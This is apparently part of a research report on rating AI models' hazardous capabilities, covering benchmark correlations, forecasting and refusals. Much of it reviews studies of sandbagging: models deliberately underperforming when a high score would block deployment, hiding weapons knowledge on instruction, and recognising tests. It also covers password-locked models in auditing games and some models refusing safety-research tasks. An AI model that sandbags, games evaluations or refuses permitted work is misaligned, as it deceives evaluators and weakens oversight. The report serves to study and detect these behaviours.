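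Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation in the variation that the general factor did not account for. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at tasks with tools from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

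### Gaps that a correlation hides

Correlations don't depend on absolute levels. If every model scored 40 points lower on computer use than on coding, the two sets of scores could still correlate perfectly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons differ greatly between domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Using nine existing benchmarks, METR estimated that the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, competition mathematics and software. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20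 months, compared with every two to six months for the intellectual tasks.

Poor tools may explain part of the gap in computer use. One benchmark's creators attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a better way of clicking might have revealed much more ability. Many of METR's estimates were also rough, because several benchmarks lacked data on how long the tasks took people. The levels are now well out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its software tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

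The lag between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models also varies by domain. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag on its index of general capability had averaged four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly, in September, and six to seven months for cybersecurity, in October. The cybersecurity estimate is based on the leading open-weight model in that domain, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A rater who had applied the general lag to cybersecurity would have overrated GLM-5.3 by two or three months of progress. But the estimates cover different months and models, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, a range that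 includes the general figure.

GLM-5.3 also shows how much results can differ within cybersecurity, because it roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, while ExploitBench requires working attacks. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

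GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 24 points on ExploitBench, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks for six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. For a hazard rating, those successes matter more than the benchmark gap.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported separate results for cybersecurity, mathematics, software engineering, and science when it assessed the earlier GLM-5.2. Reporting separate results takes more work than calculating one general score, but it doesn't hide differences between domains.

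### What a correlation implies about one model

Suppose that models average 50 points on a test of attack-building, with a standard deviation of 15, and that a score of 70 triggers extra protections. A new model hasn't taken this test, but it scored one standard deviation above average on a coding test. The two tests correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data. If the relationship is a straight line, the best forecast for the new model is

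50 + 0.79 × 15 ≈ 62

and the standard deviation of the forecast's error is

15 × √(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 9.2

The 95% prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times this error, or 44 to 80. The model might score below average or well above the threshold, and it has about a 19% chance of exceeding 70.

A forecast from many benchmarks is more accurate than a forecast from one. Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the average of the other 11, with a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations. An error of that size would narrow the interval here to between 48 and 76 and lower the chance of exceeding 70 to about 13%. With linear methods, replacing the average with three separate factors reduced the error to 0.433, but with methods based on decision trees, the average did better. Forecasts for a truly separate domain would probably be less accurate than any of these, because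 Zhu's predictors for each work benchmark included the other three work benchmarks.

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, protections are justified when the chance is above 5%, and both forecasts put it above that. The coding score alone would lower this model's chance to 5% only if the two tests correlated at about 0.98.

Data from more models would locate the line more precisely, but individual models would still be scattered around it. The interval also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the others, which would be false if its developer had trained it specifically to write attacks.

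Krumdick and colleagues tested prediction on many more tasks. They used the answers of 55 models to estimate several abilities, including a general one. They then gave each of 10 other models just 16 questions, choosing each question based on the model's previous answers, and predicted the model's accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The average error was under 7 percentage points with 16 questions and under 6 with 128. If the errors are roughly normal, an average error of 7 points implies a 95% interval of about ±17 points, close to the ±18 in the example. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested the results apply to them too.

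The test has only sixteen questions, but the method depends on the other 55 models having already attempted the target tasks. Zhu's method also needs other models' scores on the target benchmark. When no model has attempted the target task, such as building a real biological weapon, a rater has no correlation to use and must rely on a proxy task.

### Hard successes and easy failures

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models could solve hard problems while failing easy ones, so users could not find a level of difficulty below which the answers were always right. Newer models show the same pattern.

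*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested models on trivial versions of well-known puzzles, such as a river crossing in which the boat can carry everyone at once. The best reasoning models of the time consistently failed on such problems, even when they could solve differently worded ones that needed the same logic. Apparently, a model that has learned the solution to a famous puzzle may give it even when the question no longer calls for it.

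*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions. Questions about missing prerequisites, such as needing to bring the car to a car wash even when it is within walking distance, were among the hardest. The weaker open-weight models largely failed the same questions, but Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models. A list of easy questions that older models get wrong may therefore poorly predict where a new model will fail.

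Average scores follow the expected order more closely. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), whose results include models from 2026, every model did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones. The differences ranged from 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points, and most were not statistically significant. Solution length predicted errors better than the difficulty label did, and each additional step raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. At that rate, a model that gets 10% of short problems wrong would get about 22% wrong if the solutions were five steps longer.

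Some measures of task difficulty predict models' success much better than others. METR found that the time people need for a task predicts models' success well in competitive programming, but that the length of a video hardly predicts whether a model can answer questions about it. On one video benchmark, models usually scored lower on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds. The price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price is the closest of these measures to stakes, so this result is a small reason not to infer a task's difficulty from its risk.

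An agent's success rate can vary widely even among tasks of similar length. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An overall success rate of about half would have been a bad forecast for most of these tasks.

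Models, like tasks, do not always follow the expected order. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks and counted how often a larger model failed a question that a smaller one from the same family had solved. They converted each benchmark's rate into a score, e^(−12 × rate). Converting the scores back gives rates of about 1% on ARC, a science test, and 12% on SIQA, a test of social reasoning.

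The rate counts all comparisons, including questions the smaller model failed, so it understates the risk of inferring one model's success from another's. All the models scored between 24% and 53% on SIQA. If the smaller models solved 40% of its questions, larger models from the same families failed about 30% of the questions the smaller ones solved (0.12/0.40).

Some of these reversals probably reflect faulty questions or lucky guesses. Qian and colleagues use reversals to identify bad questions, much as Hardy and colleagues use correlations between questions. Qian and colleagues found fewer reversals on benchmarks with objective answers.

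Another apparent reversal results from how the test was run. Mbonimpa (2026), in *Complexity Horizons of Compressed Models in Analog Circuit Analysis*, tested three small versions of Google's Gemma 3 on electronics questions, moving to a larger version only after a smaller one failed. The 4-billion-parameter version never received the questions on six topics, including noise analysis, because the 1-billion version had already answered them correctly. The smaller version therefore seemed to have mastered topics that the larger one had not. Mbonimpa assumes that the larger version would also have answered those questions correctly, which is reasonable on average but, as Qian and colleagues' counts show, not always true.

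### Profiles instead of a single score

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the single score with a profile of abilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who adapted it to measure propensities, describe how it works:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each general ability that defines levels of demand.
2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability every test question demands.
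3. Researchers measure how the tested model's success changes as each demand rises, and estimate its level on each ability.
4. To predict success on a new task, they rate the task's demands and compare them with the model's profile.

In this invented example, a model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

| | Reasoning | Technical knowledge | Tracking details in long records |
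|---|---|---|---|
| Model's level | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Demands of a network attack | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Demands of a payroll | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The model's levels match or exceed every demand of the attack, but it will probably fail at the payroll because it loses track of details. The demands add up to 7 for the payroll and 10 for the attack, so a rater who relied on these totals would think the payroll was easier and wrongly infer that a model that succeeded at the attack would also succeed at the payroll.

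The demand ratings are based on the task itself, so a rater could use them even if no model had ever attempted the task. But the rater has to trust that the rubrics cover every ability that matters and that the language model can accurately rate the demands of a dangerous task from its description.

The ADeLe data cover 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say the method has high predictive power, including beyond the original benchmarks. They also found that propensities measured in a similar way on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Krumdick and colleagues, who estimated abilities from the pattern of answers instead of from rubrics, predicted results on new tasks better with several abilities than with one. This advantage grew as the sample questions came from more kinds of task.

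### Deciding what to test next

Even an imprecise forecast can help a developer decide which tests to run first. Suppose three models have not taken the attack-building test, and we forecast their scores from many benchmarks, with the same error as Zhu's forecasts (7.1 points here). A miss is again 19 times as bad as a false alarm (F), and the last column gives the maximum value of a perfect test.

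| Forecast | Chance of exceeding 70 | Decision without a test | Maximum value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 1 in 80,000 | No extra protections | Almost nothing |
| 62 | 13% | Extra protections | 0.87F |
| 75 | 76% | Extra protections | 0.24F |

The developer should first test the model with a forecast of 62. That model must have protections for now, but it probably doesn't need them, and a test could show that. The model with a forecast of 75 probably does need them, so testing it is less likely to change the decision.

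The 1 in 80,000 figure is not reliable enough to take literally, because it assumes that the errors follow a normal curve far into its tails and that the model resembles those used to make the forecast. Specialised models are again the likely exception, as Epoch AI cautions about its own general index. If one in 200 models with a forecast of 40 were a specialist in writing attacks, the chance would be about 400 times as high. A low forecast therefore justifies testing other models first, but not recording that this one lacks the capability.

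Forecasts provide even less support for competence ratings. The model with a forecast of 75 has a 24% chance of scoring below 70. To be 95% sure from the forecast alone that a model would reach 70, an employer would need a forecast of about 82 or higher.

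## Experiments on strategic underperformance

The forecasts in the previous section assume that a model's scores fairly represent what it can do. That assumption fails if a model deliberately scores below its ability, and more benchmark data won't help if the model holds back on those benchmarks too.

If a model underperforms only on topics that look dangerous, its successes on harmless tasks are still valid evidence, but the one-way rule doesn't let a rater apply them to the dangerous setting. If it also underperforms on harmless tasks, the rater may have no successes to apply from either setting to the other.

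### Two early experiments

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues gave a model standing instructions to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that the model gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under control instructions. It underperformed only on topics that looked dangerous, because the instructions called for wrong answers only there.

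In another 2024 experiment, Apollo Research gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model scored lower on arithmetic than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, though nobody had told it to. It underperformed because a high score would have kept it from being deployed, even though arithmetic isn't dangerous.

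The second experiment gives raters a reason not to infer from a model's failure on an easy task that it cannot do a harder one. The model scored low on arithmetic it could do, so a rater would have been wrong to rule out harder mathematics based on that score.

The downward half of the rule holds up better because it starts from a success, which a model can't achieve by holding back. If the model had already solved harder problems in a high-risk test, the rater would assume that it could do arithmetic despite the low score. For a hazard rating, poor results in the lower-risk setting shouldn't overturn that assumption unless there is evidence that the model was trying. A competence rating should still reflect the low score, because an employer can't rely on a bookkeeper who can add but sometimes chooses not to.

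### Seven models told to hide hazardous knowledge

The most detailed recent test of selective underperformance is *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). It covered seven open-weight models: two each from the DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen series, and MiMo. Each model answered 50 hazardous and 50 benign multiple-choice questions in each of three fields (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity). The hazardous questions came from WMDP, a public test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

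In some runs, the prompt included an instruction to pick an answer the model believed was wrong whenever a correct one could materially facilitate harm. The prompt was the same for both kinds of question, so the model had to work out which ones were hazardous. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| | Hazardous questions | Benign questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the instruction | 79.1–89.1% | 84.4–87.8% |
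| Fall in accuracy with the instruction | 19.6–39.3 points | 0.2–3.8 points |

Every model lost more accuracy on the hazardous questions than on the benign ones in all three repetitions. The extra loss averaged 43.9 points in chemistry, 22.4 in cybersecurity and 18.0 in biology.

These models underperformed almost entirely where the topic looked dangerous, which is the worst case for the upward half of the rule. The ranges in the table imply that, with the instruction, each model's benign score was within 8.5 points of its real accuracy on the hazardous questions, whereas its hazardous score was 19.6 to 39.3 points too low. A rater who saw only these results would have come closer to the truth by using the benign score to raise the hazardous rating, which the rule doesn't allow.

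That comparison depends on the models knowing hazardous material roughly as well as benign material. The runs without the instruction confirm that they did, but a rater would have no such runs for a model that chose to hide its knowledge.

The study's main limit is that the researchers asked for the behaviour. It shows that models can sort questions by danger and underperform on the dangerous ones, but not that they would do so unasked. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect how models follow instructions that come with a justification.

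When the models weren't instructed to answer wrongly, telling them that the task was part of an evaluation lowered accuracy on hazardous questions relative to benign ones in six of the seven models, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest shift equals about four questions in 150. When the models were instructed to answer wrongly, disclosing the evaluation had no consistent effect.

### Topics and consequences

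A model can also underperform on harmless questions if it believes that good answers will count against it. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, gave ordinary data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that they had prompted to pursue a goal and conceal it. In one condition, a note said that the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

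The model underperformed on 43% of the questions that included the note and on none of those without it. Its reasoning often included doubts about the note. After the researchers trained it further on invented documents that described the note's claims as true, it underperformed on 96% of the questions with the note and still on none without it.

The questions were the same, so their topic can't explain the difference. A rater therefore can't assume that a low score on an innocuous subject reflects the model's real ability. Whether a model underperforms depends on what it believes about the consequences of its score, and in real evaluations a dangerous topic is only one clue to those consequences.

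In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do badly on biosecurity or AI research tasks while keeping their scores on related ones. Good results on the related tasks would not have reassured anyone about biosecurity under the one-way rule, but they would not have raised a biosecurity rating either.

Models could also hold back on work that makes other systems safer. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous capability from withholding effort on tasks such as security review, monitoring and alignment research. It studies models trained to leave out hard-to-find flaws when they scan code. Such a model might have found difficult flaws in a high-risk hacking test. The downward half of the rule would then correctly credit it with the ability to find such flaws in an office's software, but it could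 still be useless as a reviewer because it leaves them out.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model that hides an ability only during evaluations has to distinguish them from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues found that models making this distinction had become more common by early 2026, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, cites several cases in released models. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned without prompting about being in an alignment evaluation.

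According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts like this can understate how often models recognise tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always lower a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* notes that a model may instead use that knowledge to cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which used its reasoning ability to circumvent a benchmark meant to measure that ability. The paper recommends that evaluators publish a claim restricted to the conditions they tested, instead of a general capability score. For a failed test, this would mean recording that the model did not succeed in a setting it may have recognised as a test.

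### The auditing games

Detecting underperformance is hard even for specialists who know it may be present. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the input contained a password. A blue team then had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tasks.

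The two underperforming models were code-named Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed across a wide range of tasks by imitating a much smaller model. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges in which it had tools. Of the two, only Oak fits the pattern of hiding ability just where the topic looks dangerous.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, measuring internal activity | The same, plus further training |
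| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Underperforming models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly accused | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the kind a real small model makes. Once the team could train the models, it found that Cedar was underperforming on purpose, but it stopped suspecting Oak, which it had been right to suspect earlier.

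Another model, Yew, was small and was not underperforming on purpose, but the red team had padded it with layers that did nothing, which made it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its weak performance for concealment. Anyone who compares a model's score with the score they expected risks the same mistake.

The blue team also used probes, which look for patterns of internal activity associated with dishonesty. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar, but they also responded to harmless double negatives, which the red team had trained two of the models to use in order to cause false readings. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their readings.

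Five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit succeeds. The red team could also design models to defeat the blue team's methods, so the task may have been harder than detecting underperformance that arises by accident. A model that had to plan its underperformance in written reasoning might be easier to catch. Written reasoning could be less helpful for catching newer models, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

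### Recovering the hidden ability

For a hazard rating, a tester only needs to elicit an ability, not prove that the model was hiding it. The auditing games suggest that eliciting it is easier.

The blue team trained models on a single correct worked example of the task, which fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later check found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Honest models also improved, in two cases by 10 points. They gained far more at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game.

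The topic of the training example made a large difference for Oak. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other kinds of task barely improved its hacking. To recover an ability that a model hides narrowly, testers may need correct examples of the dangerous task itself. They can write these for hacking challenges, but writing them for building a weapon would be much harder and sometimes unacceptable.

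Jang and colleagues likewise quickly restored their models' abilities by training the models on good examples. Reinforcement learning failed because it rewards a model's own successful attempts, and the models avoided making any. Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves the model's own goals.

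A newer approach intervenes inside the model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They measured which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when a prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly. In all four models tested, the links within groups of heads were weaker when the model underperformed. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered some of the hidden ability and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

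A stronger version of the method adjusts those heads using a few correct examples. Here are its results on WMDP, alongside those from adding random noise to the model's weights and from light fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights.

| Model | While underperforming | Noise | Light fine-tuning | Adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8% | 33.1% | 54.1% | 60.7% |
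| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 24.7% | 57.9% | 62.9% |

The examples came from a general knowledge test, and the recovery carried over to hazardous questions. But these models underperformed on both tests, as Cedar did, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a narrow case like Oak.

On two models trained to underperform without a password, adjusting the heads brought accuracy to about 52%, compared with 18% and 28% for full fine-tuning. Putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well, at 51% and 58%. Testers should try the prompt first because it takes less work.

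### Signs in the answers

When a tester can't retrain a model or look inside it, the model's answers may still show that it is underperforming on purpose. Clinical psychologists use one such sign, a score far below chance, to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores far worse must know many of the answers in order to avoid them.

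In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether below-chance scores can reveal deliberate underperformance. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. All 12 scores were above the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%, so the test flagged none of them. It also produced no false alarms in 24 comparison results without the instruction.

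Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction, and the third started favouring options near the middle of the list. The models often had the knowledge needed to score below chance. When instead prompted for the least likely answer, two of them scored below 10%, and one of those two scored 2.4% in economics.

Larger models can score below chance. In the table above, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.5% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Mistral-24B scored 24.8%, about what guessing would give, yet it recovered to 60.7%. In Qi and colleagues' study, even the largest fall from the lowest starting point would have left a model at about 40% overall. A score below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but very little can be inferred about hidden knowledge from a score at or above chance.

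Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looked instead at which answer positions were chosen. The model that had followed the instruction chose option E for about half the questions, even when the order of the options was randomised. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E, and 4.3% when it was A. Only one model showed this pattern, and nobody knows how often an honest model under an unusual prompt would show it.

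A more general check is to look for improbable combinations of right and wrong answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a formula from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers. They then prompted models to change their behaviour on a subset of the questions. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of these cases.

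The check largely missed models that changed their behaviour on every question, because those looked like ordinary models with a different level of ability. A tester can catch them only by comparing against an earlier score. Like a comparison between domains, the check can detect an Oak more easily than a Cedar. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also worked with safety benchmarks, on which the models had become more cautious, so the 80% figure might not hold for models that hide dangerous knowledge.

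*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) derives a statistical test that would distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence from a sequence of scores alone. Cacioli notes that nobody had tried the test on real models.

### Benign sibling tasks

A simple way for testers to check for selective underperformance is to pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, and investigate if the model does much worse on the dangerous one. For example, they might pair an attack on a power company's software with a puzzle that involves exploiting the same kind of flaw in a program that sorts recipes.

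Qi and colleagues' figures imply that no model scored more than 8.7 points lower on hazardous questions than on benign ones without the instruction, and that every model scored at least 12.6 points lower with it. A tester who investigated any shortfall of more than 10 points would therefore have caught all seven models and raised no false alarms.

That threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, but a real tester has to choose one in advance and allow for luck. If a model's long-run accuracy is 85% on both kinds of question, it has about a 6% chance of scoring more than 10 points lower on a given kind than on the other with 50 questions of each, but less than a 1% chance with 150.

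How much a sibling task reveals depends on what sets off the underperformance.

| Case | Where the model held back | What a benign sibling would show |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Hazardous questions | A large gap |
| Jang and colleagues | Biosecurity or AI research tasks | A large gap |
| Oak | Hacking challenges with tools | A gap, if the sibling doesn't resemble a hacking challenge |
| Cedar | Most tasks | Little or no gap |
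| Apollo Research | Arithmetic with a penalty for high scores | A gap only if the sibling has no penalty |
| Haroen and colleagues | Harmless questions labelled as a dangerous-capability test | A large gap if the sibling has no label |

The last case is the clearest because both versions contain the same questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Testers can copy this design whenever the apparent danger comes from a label or a stated consequence, but not when it comes from the subject itself, because changing the label on a question about a pathogen doesn't change what the question is about.

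In those cases, a real gap in knowledge looks the same as a hidden ability. A model whose developer had removed hazardous material from its training data might honestly score 85% on benign biology and 55% on hazardous biology. Suppose that 10% of models hide their ability and that the check flags all of them. The probability that a flagged model is hiding its ability is then 85% if 2% of honest models have a real gap of this size, but only 22% if 40% of them do.

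Training on a few correct examples can help distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks the knowledge. They may bring out knowledge the model already has, but they can't teach it a whole field. If the performance gap closes, the model already had the ability, and the hazard rating should include it whether the model was hiding it or the original prompt was poor. If the gap remains, missing knowledge becomes more likely, though the training may also have failed to stop the model from hiding what it knows.

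A model's success on a benign sibling task can show that its failure on the dangerous task needs explaining, even though the success doesn't establish the dangerous capability. The one-way rule leaves out this use of benign successes.

### The limit on negative evidence

If a model might be hiding an ability, there is a limit to what failures can prove. Let p be the rater's initial probability that the model has the capability, and s the probability that it hides the capability if it has it. A hiding model fails every time. A capable model that isn't hiding succeeds at a rate r on each independent attempt, so it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. After n failures, the probability that the model is capable is

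p[s + (1 − s)(1 − r)ⁿ] / (p[s + (1 − s)(1 − r)ⁿ] + 1 − p)

As the number of attempts grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks to zero and leaves

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

When p is 0.5 and s is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. The next table shows how quickly the failures stop helping when r is 10%.

| Failures in a row | Probability of the capability if models never hide | Probability if a capable model hides 10% of the time |
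|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 29% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

If missing a capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, protections are justified when the probability that the model has the capability is above 5%. If models never hid their abilities, thirty failures on a test would be enough to justify removing the protections, but if there is a 10% chance that a model hides them, no number of failures is enough.

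Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the largest s at which failures could ever clear the bar.

| Initial probability of the capability | Largest acceptable chance of hiding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 1.3% |

Hiding a capability therefore matters most when a model probably has it, as with a new frontier model that has done well on every related task. For a weak model with a 10% prior probability of having the capability, a rater could tolerate considerable doubt about the model's honesty.

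It is pessimistic to assume that a model hiding its capabilities always fails the test. Qi and colleagues' models still answered many hazardous questions correctly while following the instruction to hide what they could do. On a task that nobody can pass by luck, such as producing a working attack, a single success would be enough to establish the capability for a hazard rating.

Once repeating the same test stops helping, the rater needs evidence that bears on s. Retraining is probably the best source. If training on correct examples brought out 90% of hidden abilities, a capable model would have only a 1% chance of still failing afterwards, and the 9.1% chance that a failing model is capable would fall to 1.0%. In the auditing games, training recovered the ability of both underperforming models, but two successes out of two show with 95% confidence only that the method works at least 22%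 of the time. At that rate, the chance that a failing model is capable would be 7.2%, still above the bar. Five successes out of five would bring it below the bar, provided that the five models resembled the new one.

A check for improbable answers could also help. If it caught 80% of hiding models and flagged 10% of honest ones, a clean result would reduce the probability that a model is hiding from 9.1% to 2.2%. The check works only for selective hiding, so a rater would have to combine it with a method that can catch a model like Cedar, such as a comparison with earlier scores.

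Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. Suppose a model deliberately underperforms only when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine out of ten. If the tests are different enough for the recognitions to be independent, the model has a 4.2% chance of recognising all 30 in a set of 30. Thirty copies of the same test would count as one, because the model could recognise them all from the same clue.

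Surveys of other models provide weaker evidence. Haroen and colleagues surveyed 13 open-weight models and found no reliable case of one concealing misaligned behaviour without being told to. If those models were a random sample of the kind being rated, the result would rule out only concealment rates above 21%. To lower that limit below the 5.3% needed for a prior of 50%, they would have had to find no case among 56 models. The survey also used scenarios that tempted models to misbehave rather than tests of dangerous capabilities, and a more capable model might behave differently.

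If none of this brings the probability below the bar, the developer has to keep the protections.

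## Differences between domains that involve no strategy

A model can score lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones without hiding anything. It may openly refuse, never have learned the relevant facts, lack the training or tools the task requires, or be able to do the task but be inclined to do something else. The right rating depends on the cause. A rater who credits a model with virology ability because of its other biology scores will be right if the model is refusing questions it could answer, but wrong if its developer removed virology from its training data.

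### Refusals

TroubleshootingBench tests practical laboratory skill. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. In each question, someone makes a realistic mistake that causes the experiment to fail, and the model has to find and correct it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% if every question it refused is counted as a success.

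If the lower figure gives refusals no credit, the two figures are the lowest and highest scores Astra could have had if it had attempted every question. The gap between them would then imply that it refused about 15% of the questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra about 57% on TroubleshootingBench, which is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

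OpenAI compares four such tests with thresholds based on how well human experts do. The last column applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86% |
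| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57% |

The tacit knowledge test is the only one where the treatment of refusals determines whether Astra passes the threshold. Astra refused the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, and a rater who used the raw score would have concluded that it fell well short of the experts.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious but makes models hard to compare. Training a model to refuse more of the questions it would have got wrong raises its adjusted score without changing its ability. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training of this kind.

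Testing a helpful-only version avoids the need for an adjustment. OpenAI used one in its tests of more advanced biological design, where it made little difference. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, and 0.45 on predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, compared with 0.42. Refusals therefore probably did not keep Astra below the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. Because the helpful-only version can also score lower, testers should try both and use the higher score for a hazard rating, as OpenAI does.

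Some apparent refusals come from the service around the model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and separated the models' written refusals from replies that the service had silently blocked. The silent blocking rate reached 78.6% in the worst case. Such a filter protects users of that service, but the model itself might not refuse someone who reached it by another route.

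Models also refuse work unrelated to weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks. A rater who saw only the unfinished work could have mistaken these open refusals for a lack of skill or for sabotage.

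### Missing knowledge

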